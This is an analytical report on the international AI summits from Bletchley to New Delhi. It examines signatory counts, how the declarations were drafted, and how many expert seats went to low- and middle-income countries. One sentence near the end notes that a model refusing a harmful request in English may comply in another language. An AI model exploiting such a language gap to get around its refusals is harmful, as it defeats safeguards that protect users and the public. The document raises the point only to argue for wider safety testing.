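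A day later, ministers from 27 countries agreed to the second text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Nine of the countries were LMICs: India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye and Ukraine. Brazil, China and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley declaration but not this statement, and Mexico and New Zealand were new.

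The leaders kept only part of the important text for themselves. Their declaration is about building and connecting AI safety institutes, which few poorer countries had. The ministers' statement includes arguably the most concrete plan in either text, an agreement to work out the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe, for example because it could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Kenya and Rwanda signed up to that work on the same terms as the United States.

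The ministers treated developing countries differently in one respect. In the inclusivity section of their statement, they encouraged these countries to take part in joint discussions about the UN's development goals. The safety section has no similar invitation. In the leaders' text, ten governments, all of them high-income, promised to "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in conversations about governing AI.

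The number of countries that "signed at Seoul" is ten or 27, depending on the text. All ten of the leaders' countries are among the 27, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

China took part in the Seoul summit but did not sign the statement. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, describes Chinese representatives from government, civil society, universities and companies attending in person and joining the discussions on safety. Neither the release nor the statement lists China as a signatory, and neither includes a reason.

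The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* reports instead that Chinese representatives and companies signed "ministerial and business statements". The official lists are more reliable for the ministerial statement. The confusion may have arisen because a Chinese firm was among the 16 that, according to the British release, signed a separate set of safety commitments. A company's signature does not commit its government, even in China, where companies and the government can be close.

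China's absence from the Seoul ministers' statement barely affects the share of signing countries that are LMICs. With China, that share would have been 10 of 28, the same as at Bletchley. The absence makes a large difference by population, and is the main reason the statement covers 42% of the world's people instead of about 60%.

Eight of the 27 signatories are missing from the British government's list of participants: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. Four of the eight are LMICs, and they account for almost half of the LMIC signatures. The government last updated the list on 13 June, three weeks after the summit, so time pressure does not explain the gap.

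The statement adds to the evidence that the list was incomplete, although some of the eight may have endorsed the text from their capitals. The ministers describe their text as based on the discussion at their session. The two lists together also contain 28 countries, the number the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reports for the ministers' discussions. If the eight did attend, Kenya and Nigeria were in Seoul as well as Rwanda, and Africa's presence did not shrink after Bletchley. Brazil is the only LMIC from the Bletchley list that is missing from both Seoul lists.

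### The two refusals in Paris

The United States and Britain both signed at Bletchley and Seoul but refused to sign in Paris. Reuters reported that the United States gave no immediate reason. A spokesperson for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest" and that it would keep working with France.

That explains very little, since any government could say it about any text. A British spokesperson gave the press a more specific reason, reported in the trade magazine HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The government felt that the declaration offered too little of practical use on global governance. This complaint that the text was too weak is plausible on its face. The governments in Paris commended the earlier summits' work on safety and noted the voluntary commitments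 made there, but added little of their own on the subject.

In these accounts, neither government objected to the number of countries involved or to LMICs having a say. Both later signed the New Delhi declaration, which had 32 more signatories than the Paris one and a higher share of LMICs. The New Delhi text is no stricter than the Paris text, so Britain's decision to sign it is hard to reconcile with the reason it gave for refusing a year earlier. Britain may have changed its view of what counts as useful, or it may not have wanted to be left out a second time. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the text came out late on the Saturday, a day later than most people expected, with the support of both the United States and China.

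The two refusals had little effect on the country count. Had both governments signed in Paris, LMICs would have been 18 of 60 signatories, or 30%. The refusals had a greater effect on what the list represents, because China signed the Paris statement but the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, did not. The Seoul statement has the US signature but not China's. Of the texts with LMIC signatories, only those from Bletchley and New Delhi have both.

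### South Africa, Nigeria and Türkiye

South Africa signed only in Paris. It is on the Canadian list of signatories and on the French one, in the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). It is not on the lists from Bletchley, Seoul or New Delhi. It was not on the Bletchley guest list either, so it probably had no chance to sign there.

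Nigeria, by contrast, signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris but is missing from the New Delhi list. It had been one of the more active LMICs in Paris, where it was among nine founding members of a platform for public-interest AI projects, along with Kenya, Morocco and India. A sudden objection to the whole summit process is therefore unlikely, but Nigeria could have objected to the New Delhi text in particular. Its absence could also reflect a delay in getting approval at home.

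The number of African signatories rose from seven in Paris to 12 in New Delhi, an increase of about 70%, but the number of people living in those countries rose only from about 425 million to about 485 million. Nigeria, with 230 million people, and South Africa, with 64 million, signed in Paris but not in New Delhi, which offset most of the population added by newcomers such as Egypt, Ethiopia and Tanzania. Seychelles and Mauritius add two countries to the count but fewer than 1.5 million people.

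Türkiye has attracted less attention, although it signed at Bletchley and Seoul and has signed nothing since. Seven of the 58 countries that signed in Paris, including Thailand and Djibouti, did not sign in New Delhi. Four of the seven were LMICs, two were high-income countries (Monaco and Uruguay), and the other was the Vatican. The dropouts made up 22% of the 18 LMICs that signed in Paris, compared with 5% of the 39 high-income countries. These are small numbers, and one or two late signatures could change the comparison, but they suggest that poorer countries' participation in the series is less settled, which a rising total would not reveal.

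### Why the published totals differ

Press counts of the signatories in Paris range from 58 to 64, mostly because reporters counted different things on different days.

The French president's office issued a list on 11 February with 58 numbered countries and 15 organisations. South Asia Times' *58 countries except US,UK sign Paris Summit statement for inclusive AI* (2025) repeated both numbers, and The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) also reported 58 countries. But the French list has Estonia twice, as numbers 15 and 16, so it contains 57 countries. The Canadian list does contain 58, because it has Estonia once and adds Cambodia, which presumably joined a little later.

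Other reports counted organisations as well as countries. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* gives "60 signatories so far", which fits the 58 countries plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* reports 63 signatories, consisting of 61 countries and the same two bodies. HRD reports 64, including the Vatican and the two unions. CSIS also gives a total of 61, but it includes regional blocs, unlike Climate Action's 61 countries. Few reports counted the other organisations on the French list, including the UN, the AI company Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po.

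The hosts have encouraged some of this. According to a note at the end of the Bletchley Declaration, references to "countries" include international organisations, and the UK government placed the European Union between China and France in its alphabetical list of countries. The French list has an entry for the European Commission "and the 27 member states", but it also lists each member state by name, so anyone who took that entry literally would count them twice.

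The New Delhi totals are easier to reconcile because the list grew in steps. When the summit closed, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave the total as 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Many outlets added these together and reported 88. The two organisations are the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor rural areas.

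Bangladesh signed next, bringing the list to 89 names. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) reproduces the list from that stage. Costa Rica and Guatemala followed. The Indian IT ministry then announced a total of 91 countries and organisations, the news agency IANS reported in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The headline of The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) uses "nations" for all 91, although the article itself correctly describes them as countries and organisations. Colombia joined later. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs now has 92 names, of which 90 are countries.

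## Drafting: who set the agenda and wrote the texts

Host governments have the most control over a summit declaration because they choose the subject and write the first draft. Co-chairs and leaders of working groups have the next most control. Governments that comment on a draft also have some influence, though mostly over sentences that others have proposed.

The host usually chooses themes several months ahead and appoints officials to prepare the summit. These officials typically draft the text, send it to the governments they want to consult, take comments and settle the wording before the leaders arrive. By then a president or minister can sign or stay away, but it is generally too late to add a paragraph.

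None of the four hosts appears to have published its drafts or a record of who asked for which changes. Most of the evidence comes from leaks and from the European Union, whose member states have to approve a declaration before the European Commission can endorse it on their behalf. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the timetable for Paris. The member states authorised the Commission to negotiate on 2 December 2024, discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January, and received a final version on 4 February, six days before the summit.

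The 27 governments, all of them high-income, had three chances to comment. Kenya and Indonesia may have had as many, but they have no equivalent of the Council whose papers would show it. The European papers are evidence that Europeans had a say, but they don't show that other countries had none.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain was the only host at Bletchley, so it led the drafting. Jonathan Black represented the prime minister at the summit alongside Clifford. According to the Ditchley Foundation's profile *Jonathan Black*, he has also been Britain's sherpa for the G7 and G20, the official who negotiates a summit text on a leader's behalf. In that job he would have dealt with his counterparts from Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and Türkiye, the five G20 members among the ten LMICs that signed at Bletchley. There is no record of whether he consulted any of the ten about the declaration.

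The recorded consultation, four workshops before the summit, was with British institutions. Other governments must have seen the text in advance, since 28 countries could hardly have agreed to it on the spot. But Britain has not published which governments commented or what they asked for.

The text offers only weak clues about who shaped it. The signatories welcome international work on "inclusive economic growth, sustainable development and innovation" in the opening paragraph of the UK government's version, and help for developing countries further on. India or Kenya may have asked for these lines. British officials could also have included them unprompted, because such phrases are routine in UN and G20 documents.

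Britain then co-chaired the Seoul summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. That gave it a drafting role at two summits in a row. No LMIC is known to have had a drafting role at either summit. The hosts' three priorities became the title of the ministers' statement, so nine LMICs signed a text whose outline two high-income governments had chosen. LMICs had no part in the leaders' declaration.

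### The French organisation

France set up a much larger operation. The French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* describes a special envoy, Anne Bouverot, and five thematic envoys, each coordinating a group on one subject: the future of work, trust in AI, public-interest AI, innovation and culture, or global governance. More than 700 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society took part from the summer of 2024. A steering committee above the groups met five times to give "high-level guidelines".

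It is unclear how many LMICs sat on that committee. It had about 40 member countries and international institutions according to the press kit, and about 30 according to the French Foreign Ministry. Neither gives a full list. The committee's members included India, the European Commission and EU member states. Australia belonged to both the committee and the working groups "that led the summit outcomes", according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*.

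Seven hundred people were too many to write a two-page declaration together, and belonging to a group did not guarantee seeing a draft. But the consultations seem to have had some effect. The Future Society, a non-profit, helped organise a public consultation before the summit. Nick Moës, who runs it, told the AI policy newsletter Transformer, which had obtained the draft declaration, that the planned observatory on AI's energy use matched recommendations his organisation had received.

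### What changed in the Paris text

Most of the important changes came early. Frank Hersey, a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, saw a draft in December 2024. He reported in *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit* (2024) that the French hoped for an international consensus on a system of AI governance. They also expected a new global forum, with contributions from bodies such as the OECD and the network of AI safety institutes. The published text includes neither. Instead, governments reaffirm their commitment to the dialogue and scientific panel planned at the UN.

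The passage on safety became weaker too. An early draft would have committed governments to "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul, according to *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025). In the final version, governments only "note" those promises, and the text no longer mentions the work of the safety institutes.

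The language on development may also have softened. The Élysée's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025), a separate text from the French president's office, quotes the declaration as aiming "to close all digital divides". The published declaration says "to bridge digital divides". The office apparently copied from an older draft. The change is a small but real loss for poorer countries, because a government can say it has helped to bridge a divide long before anyone could say the divide is closed.

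The AI Action Summit statement was almost finished by 30 January. Transformer's *Leaked* reproduces the draft of that date, and the EU's copy is from 7 February. Apart from capital letters and abbreviations, these two versions and the text that the Prime Minister of Canada published after the summit differ in only three places.

| Passage | 30 January draft | EU copy, 7 February | Published text |
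|---|---|---|---|
| Number of countries taking part | "XX" | "XX" | "over 100" |
| Other work on AI governance | Governments take note of discussions in international forums | "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance" | Same as 30 January |
| Military AI | No footnote | A footnote limits the statement to civil uses | No footnote |

The footnote may have been lost when people copied the text onto web pages. The sentence about a mapping is harder to explain, because it replaced an older sentence that later reappeared. Either the organisers reversed the change in the last few days, or France was handling two versions at once and the EU had the one that was not adopted.

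EU member states probably approved the version with the mapping. They voted on the text of 4 February, and the cover note of 7 February mentions only a "minor update in the title" since then. If so, the declaration that the Commission endorsed in Paris differed by one sentence from the one member states had approved. The change was harmless, but it would show that the host kept control of the wording even after 27 governments had voted.

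A country could also be consulted and still be poorly informed. The Council of the European Union attached a statement from Italy to its record of the vote. In it, Italy reserved its decision on joining the new public-interest AI platform because there were "not enough details about it available". Italy is a G7 member and had access to every draft the Commission presented. A country with a smaller foreign ministry and no such access would presumably have known less.

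The leak let outsiders react to the draft, but too late to change its wording. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft "says effectively nothing except for platitudes" and that Britain should consider refusing to sign if the United States did. Neither country signed. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the leaked statement as "the talk of the town" by the first morning.

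### What India's co-chairing changed

India co-chaired the Paris summit. In practice, according to the French government, India sat on the steering committee, belonged to all five groups and co-chaired the one on global governance. Abhishek Singh of India's IT ministry led that group with Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs.

The group's record is the best available test of India's influence. Singh and Verdier report in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations met over seven months. The participants tried to identify which issues need governing and where existing efforts overlap or leave gaps, before anyone proposed a new structure.

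The group's list of issues starts with five OECD principles, from inclusive growth to accountability, and most OECD members are high-income countries. The group then added other issues, including linguistic and cultural diversity, market structure and "democratic access" to AI resources. It also gave public infrastructure and skills the same importance for good governance as written commitments. These additions are closer to what many low- and middle-income countries ask for, and to India's policy of building digital services as public infrastructure. But France also has a long record of defending linguistic diversity, so the additions did not clearly come from India.

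The group made less progress on the harder questions. Its discussions of how national rules and standards should fit together were "inconclusive". The co-chairs favoured designing a full system of AI governance but acknowledged that the group had not properly debated this.

The group also compiled a review of existing initiatives, based on reports from the organisations running them. Singh and Verdier did not publish it, saying they had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to check those reports, but they left it available to the group's members, the organisations concerned and the people carrying out the UN's Global Digital Compact. The decision was scrupulous, but it meant most governments could not read the main product of the only group India co-chaired. The sentence about a mapping, which almost certainly referred to this review, was then removed from the declaration.

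The Paris text's support for open AI models and opposition to market concentration are better evidence of Indian influence. Hersey reported that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called at the summit for open-source systems and for democratising technology. However, France wanted the same things for its own reasons. In the press kit, the French government presents the open-source developers Mistral AI and Hugging Face as national assets. Because the two co-chairs agreed on these points, readers cannot tell from the final text which of them was responsible for including them.

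India clearly gained experience and the role of host for the next summit. Its officials had sat in every French working group, and a year later India also used working groups to prepare its own summit. Four LMICs, including India, also gained a role outside the declaration as founders of Current AI, a public-interest platform and, according to the Atlantic Council, a $400 million project. Founding a funded project may well give them more influence over what happens next than commenting on a declaration.

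### Seven working groups for New Delhi

India spread the work more widely. It divided the New Delhi summit into seven themes, which it called chakras, and set up a working group for each, with an Indian chair and two partner countries as co-chairs. Seven of the 14 partners were LMICs: Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. Including India, LMICs held 14 of the 21 chairs, or two thirds, which is about the same as their share of UN members, but India held seven of those 14.

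India had a more senior role than its partners in the working groups. An invitation from the summit's secretariat, published by the Embassy of India in Lima as *Cumbre sobre el impacto de la IA en la India 2026* (2025), describes the group on inclusion as "led by India with Switzerland and Nigeria serving as Co-Chairs". For the group on economic growth, IndiaAI's *AI for Economic Growth & Social Good Working Group* has a long biography of the Indian chair, Debjani Ghosh of the government think tank NITI Aayog. It lists the Netherlands and Indonesia without naming an official from either.

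Joining a group was easier than getting onto the French steering committee. The secretariat asked foreign missions to pass its invitation to any relevant ministry, and the first meeting on inclusion was online. The embassy in Peru posted the invitation on a Saturday for a 90-minute meeting on the Monday at 6:30 a.m. Lima time. Ministries may have heard earlier through diplomatic channels, but if not, few would have had time to prepare a position.

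Local organisations again had an advantage. IT for Change, an Indian civil society group, took part in consultations held by the chairs of three working groups, according to its *AI development in India*. But Digital India, a government programme, announced that the group on safe and trusted AI would meet behind closed doors in Chennai in December 2025, with some members online.

Komaitis and Hickock (2025), in *Shaping the Road to the AI Impact Summit in India*, observe that each summit "adopts its own structure, tone, and priorities". This makes it hard for a small government to build on what it learned at the last one. Their account of a workshop before the New Delhi summit includes a warning that countries without computing power, research funding or technical infrastructure cannot shape AI governance around their own priorities, even when they are present. Co-chairing does not remove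 that problem, because an official still needs staff who can read a technical draft and propose improvements.

### What changed late in New Delhi

The working groups determined the declaration's structure, which has one section for each of the seven themes. Their influence on the wording is less certain. The earliest version to have surfaced is the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a copy dated 10 February that the Council describes as "revised", so India had made those revisions before then.

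Almost nothing changed afterwards. The 13 February copy, the Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), has the same wording. The final text from the Embassy of India, Belgrade, corrects "complimentarily" to "complementarity" and "work to fostering" to "work to foster", and adds international organisations alongside countries in the heading above the signatures. The Austrian Parliament's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) page lists the text on the agenda of a meeting of EU ambassadors on 18 February, the day before leaders gathered. By then the ambassadors could approve or delay the text, but the drafting was over.

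The public saw the text later still. MLex's *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026), published on 20 February before India released the declaration, relied on a draft that the EU was considering. That day Vaishnaw, the Indian IT minister, told reporters the declaration would be a day late because "we are just trying to maximise the number" of signatories, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). He had more than 70 and hoped for more than 80. More signatories joined during the extra day, but the wording did not change.

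Two headings in the declaration suggest what the earlier revision may have been about. "Secure and Trusted AI" corresponds to the working group on "Safe & Trusted AI", and "Access for Social Empowerment" to the group on "Inclusion for Social Empowerment". The words "safety" and "inclusive" do not occur in the text, while "voluntary" occurs ten times.

These changes would have suited the United States. Before Paris, Transformer had doubted that the Trump administration would sign a statement focused on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability, and the administration did not sign. In New Delhi the American delegation said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. The United States then signed a declaration that contains nothing about global governance. India may have removed the words to satisfy the United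 States or to get as many signatures as possible, and no published draft shows which. If it was to satisfy the United States, a government with no known drafting role influenced the wording more than the co-chairs of the group on inclusion did.

### Whether the content moved

If drafting roles matter, the declarations should have reflected the concerns of LMICs more closely as LMICs took on more of the drafting. The table compares the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministers' statement, the Paris statement and the New Delhi declaration on five subjects.

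| Subject | Bletchley | Seoul ministers | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing countries | Policies to help them build AI capacity are welcome | Encouragement to join discussions on the UN's development goals | A need to "assist" them in building AI capacity | No mention by name |
| Capacity and skills | General support | Cooperation on research and training | Projects through a new platform | A full section on skills, with voluntary principles |
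| Access to computing power | None | No commitment to poorer countries | One of several areas for the new platform | A voluntary charter on access to AI resources |
| Language | None | Linguistic diversity in how AI is built and used | Linguistic diversity, in a list of issues to consider | None |
| Frontier risk | Main subject | Plan to define thresholds for severe risk | Earlier commitments noted | None, but a section on security |

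Access to AI resources has risen the most of any topic, from absent in the Bletchley text to first of the seven themes in the New Delhi text. In the latter, governments recognise the importance of making AI resources affordable so that "all countries" can develop and use AI. This is close to what a country without large data centres would ask for, and it appeared in this form only when a low- or middle-income country was the host. However, the governments only "take note of" the charter meant to achieve this, and they promise no money or chips.

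On other subjects, the texts moved in the opposite direction. The New Delhi declaration is the only one of the four that never mentions developing countries as a group, although it came from the only summit that an LMIC hosted. It also does not mention the UN's development goals, which appear in the other three. Perhaps the drafters thought a text mostly about spreading AI did not need to single anyone out. "All countries" is more respectful than "assist developing countries", but it gives a poor country less to quote when it asks a rich one for help.

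The strangest omission from the New Delhi text is linguistic diversity. According to the secretariat's invitation, the inclusion group aimed to open up opportunities "across languages, abilities, geographies, and cultures", and India has 22 officially scheduled languages. Ministers in Seoul had already endorsed a line on linguistic diversity, at a summit hosted by two high-income countries.

Frontier risk became less prominent in the summit texts as LMICs gained drafting roles, though the two changes may not be connected. At Bletchley, governments warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI systems that do not do what people want. In Seoul, ministers planned to prepare proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement does not mention thresholds. In New Delhi, governments wrote of "potential security aspects"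 that need to be better understood.

The decline in attention to AI safety began in France, with representatives of rich countries. Bouverot had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" before the summit, as Transformer reported, and Vance told the audience in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Among LMICs, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all signed the plan for thresholds in Seoul. India later did little to restore the subject, so it shares responsibility for the New Delhi text.

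Drafting roles therefore seem to have had more influence on which themes got a section than on what governments promised under each. A host can choose seven themes on its own, but firm commitments need the consent of the governments that would have to fund or follow them. India was also trying to collect as many signatures as possible.

### Nigeria and Kigali

Six of the seven LMIC co-chairs signed in New Delhi, compared with fewer than a third of LMICs overall. The exception was Nigeria, which co-chaired the inclusion group. Governments keen enough to co-chair a group were probably inclined to sign anyway, so the comparison does not prove that co-chairing made them more likely to sign.

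How much Nigeria did as co-chair is also uncertain. The Hans India's *IndiaAI, MeitY, IITH host working group meeting on inclusion for social empowerment* names the speakers who opened a meeting of the group in January 2026. They include the Indian chair and Thomas Schneider, a senior Swiss official, but no Nigerian. This is weak evidence, because the report covers an opening session and a Nigerian official may have spoken later or joined online. But a listed co-chair may have done a lot of work or almost none, so counting the 14 partners as 14 authors means assuming that they all did a lot.

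Rwanda had much more control over the Global AI Summit on Africa, which it hosted in Kigali in April 2025, less than two months after Paris. The meeting focused mainly on African jobs, data and computing power, which had been marginal at Bletchley. It produced an Africa Declaration on AI, with plans for a $60 billion fund.

The Kigali summit is not part of the main series, although governments named it first in the Paris statement among the "next AI milestones" at which they would follow up on their commitments. The Africa Declaration was a text for African governments. They could write what they wanted because the United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, were not being asked to sign.

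## Expert seats: who advises on the science

Governments negotiate declarations but leave most of the science to experts. An expert seat is a place on a body that reviews evidence, tests AI models or gives advice. Experts don't sign agreements for their countries, but they can affect what governments later agree to, because a minister who wants to call a risk serious or exaggerated needs an expert to cite.

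Governments nominate some experts and can replace them. Kenya and the United States both replaced their nominees on the panel that advises the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that began at Bletchley. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists Nusu Mwamanzi of Kenya's ICT ministry and Saif Khan of the US Commerce Department. By July 2025, each country had put forward a different official, according to the UK government's list of the report's panel members.

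Other experts, like those on the UN Advisory Body, serve in a personal capacity, so no government can recall them. In practice, the difference between them and government nominees is less clear. The UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists Omar Sultan Al Olama, the Emirati minister for AI, who could hardly set aside his government's policy even in a personal capacity. Brazil's nominee to the Safety Report is a professor at the University of São Paulo and is probably freer to disagree with his government than a minister would be.

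Nationality is also a weak guide to whose interests an expert voices. The UN listed James Manyika under Zimbabwe, Mira Murati under Albania and Nazneen Rajani under India when they worked for Google, OpenAI and Hugging Face. The UN's *Panel Members*, which covers its newer Scientific Panel, lists Rita Orji, a professor in Canada, under Nigeria and Adji Bousso Dieng, who teaches at Princeton, under Senegal. People who have moved abroad may know their home country's problems very well, but their salaries, grants and colleagues are elsewhere. It therefore makes sense to count experts twice where possible, once by the country listed and once by the country of their employer's headquarters.

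### Nominees and writers on the Safety Report

After Bletchley, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair a report on what the most capable general-purpose AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Staff from Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, the Montreal institute Bengio founded, run the report's secretariat.

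Each government invited to Bletchley nominates one member of an advisory panel, as do the European Union, the OECD and the UN. Of the 30 countries on the panel for the first full report, 11 (37%) were low- or middle-income countries. These were the ten that signed at Bletchley, plus Mexico. Mexico's place on the panel suggests that Britain had invited it to the summit, although it was not on the guest list or among the countries represented.

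The same 11 low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) nominated experts for the second report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The United States, which still had a nominee in July 2025, is not on the new list. Its departure raised the LMIC share to 38% (11 of 29), but the number of experts from LMICs did not increase.

Panel members do not write the report. According to the second edition, they "provided technical feedback only", and the writers took up comments from them and other reviewers "where appropriate". The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page on procedures allows dissenting views to appear in the text if the experts cannot reach a consensus, but the writing team, under Bengio, has full discretion over the content.

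Almost nobody on that team works for an institution in an LMIC. The first full report had 30 writers, including the scientific lead and the lead writer. Only one, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing, worked for an LMIC organisation. Another was at a university in Hong Kong, a high-income economy. The second report had 33 writers, and Ng was again the only one from an LMIC organisation, so the share was 3% both times. No writer on either report worked for an institution in Africa, Latin America or India.

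The senior advisers, a separate group of prominent researchers who review drafts, are slightly more geographically varied. Three of the 24 on the second report (13%) work in low- and middle-income countries, two of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing and one at the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil. Outside reviewers included the African Centre for Technology Studies and NASSCOM, India's technology industry association.

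Counting writers by institution misses some people from LMICs. Hoda Heidari worked on the first report from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and the UN lists her under Iran. There may well be others, since Bengio's lists give writers' institutions but not their nationalities. Governments also have a good reason not to pick the writers, because the report could then turn into a negotiated text. And a chair who recruits people with a record of publishing on frontier AI will find most of them in North America and Europe. But this does not fully explain the 3% figure, since the panel and the senior advisers include researchers in Brazil and India who could presumably have written a chapter.

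The choice of writers matters because they also help decide what the report covers. The 2025 edition had a section on the "global AI R&D divide", the gap between countries in AI research and development, but the 2026 edition does not. After what Bengio describes as "extensive consultation", he and his colleagues narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI and left broader questions to other bodies such as the UN's Scientific Panel. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian IT minister, wrote that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to computing power is essential.

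The 11 LMICs kept their seats on the panel, but the report lost a section of particular interest to poorer countries. Some of those countries' nominees may have favoured the change. A report that covered everything would be less useful to a government that mainly wants to know whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Kenya and the network of safety institutes

In Seoul, the ten countries in the leaders' session and the European Union announced a plan to connect their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were the European Commission and nine countries: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only low- or middle-income country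 among the nine (11%). It was also the only African member, as Kenya's public broadcaster, KBC, noted in *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*.

Germany and Italy, which had signed the leaders' text in Seoul, were potential members of the international network of AI safety institutes until September 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). US cabinet members Gina Raimondo and Antony Blinken then announced that the last place would go to Kenya, which had not signed the text. Germany and Italy still take part through the EU.

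Having an institute was the natural condition for joining the network. Members planned to compare their methods for testing models, develop tests together and share information about risks. This work requires technical staff, and a government without an institute would have few to send. CSIS found that the more established institutes had about 20 to 30 staff, and that budgets were mostly around $10 million a year, though Britain's was about £50 million.

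But the network never formally required members to have an institute. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) points out that it had no written procedure for deciding eligibility. Its mission statement covers "government mandated offices" as well as institutes. Neither Kenya nor Australia had said clearly whether it would set up an institute, and France had only a testing programme that might become one. If three of the nine countries could join without an institute, the lack of one does not explain why Brazil, India and Indonesia were left out.

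Formal rules could have made matters worse for Kenya. Adan and colleagues proposed full voting rights only for countries with an established institute or an equivalent national body. Countries just beginning work on AI safety, probably including Kenya, would have been associate members, who could join working groups but not vote. CSIS similarly suggested that members' say in the network should eventually be proportionate to the money, time and expertise they contribute.

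There are reasonable arguments for such limits. More members would make it harder to agree, and governments may not want to share details of a dangerous capability with a country that has weak computer security. CSIS, however, thought that developing countries might notice risks that the current members and their companies had missed. Adan and colleagues argued that more members would give the network greater legitimacy, but they doubted that every country should build its own institute. They suggested that regional institutes could each represent several countries. That would suit countries that cannot spend $10 million a year on testing models, but they would have to share a seat.

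In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the members as "representing major global economies". That description does not fit Kenya, a member, well, and several of the world's largest economies, including China, India and Brazil, are not members.

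The network's membership had not changed when it met in Seoul in July 2026. By then it had completed its first guide to good practice for organisations that test AI models. Members also published papers on open questions in testing. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists three, written by the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes. Kenya may have contributed to the joint guide, but there is less evidence of its work than of its membership.

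Researchers from poorer countries have started a network of their own. At its launch, several speakers complained that Kenya was the only Global South country in the institutes' network, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*. Its planned projects include multilingual tests for AI models. A model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply in another language, so there are technical as well as political reasons to involve more countries in testing.

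### The UN Advisory Body and its company members

The UN recruited individuals, so it had more freedom to balance nationalities than a group of governments or institutes has. Of the 39 members of the High-level Advisory Body, 38 are listed with a country; the exception is Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy. Under the World Bank income classification in force in October 2023, 16 of the 38 (42%) came from LMICs: eight from upper-middle-income, seven from lower-middle-income and one from low-income countries. The 16 include the member from Russia, which was still classified as an LMIC.

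Europe and Asia (including the Middle East) had 12 members each. Africa had six, Latin America and the Caribbean four, North America three and Oceania one. Africa therefore had 16% of the members, although it has 28% of UN member states.

Five of the 16 members from LMICs worked for organisations based in high-income countries. Manyika, Murati and Rajani worked at technology companies, Vanina Martinez of Argentina at a Spanish research institute, and Abeba Birhane of Ethiopia at the Mozilla Foundation in the United States. Counted by employer, LMICs had 11 of the 38 members, or 29%. Low-income countries had none, because Birhane was the only member from one.

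Company executives were prominent in the coverage of the new body. Reuters' *United Nations creates advisory body to address AI governance* (2023) named Murati, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft. With Manyika and Rajani, five of the 39 members worked for technology companies. One objection to including them is that they were advising on rules that might one day bind their employers. But companies hold much of the knowledge about frontier AI, and five members could not outvote the other 34.

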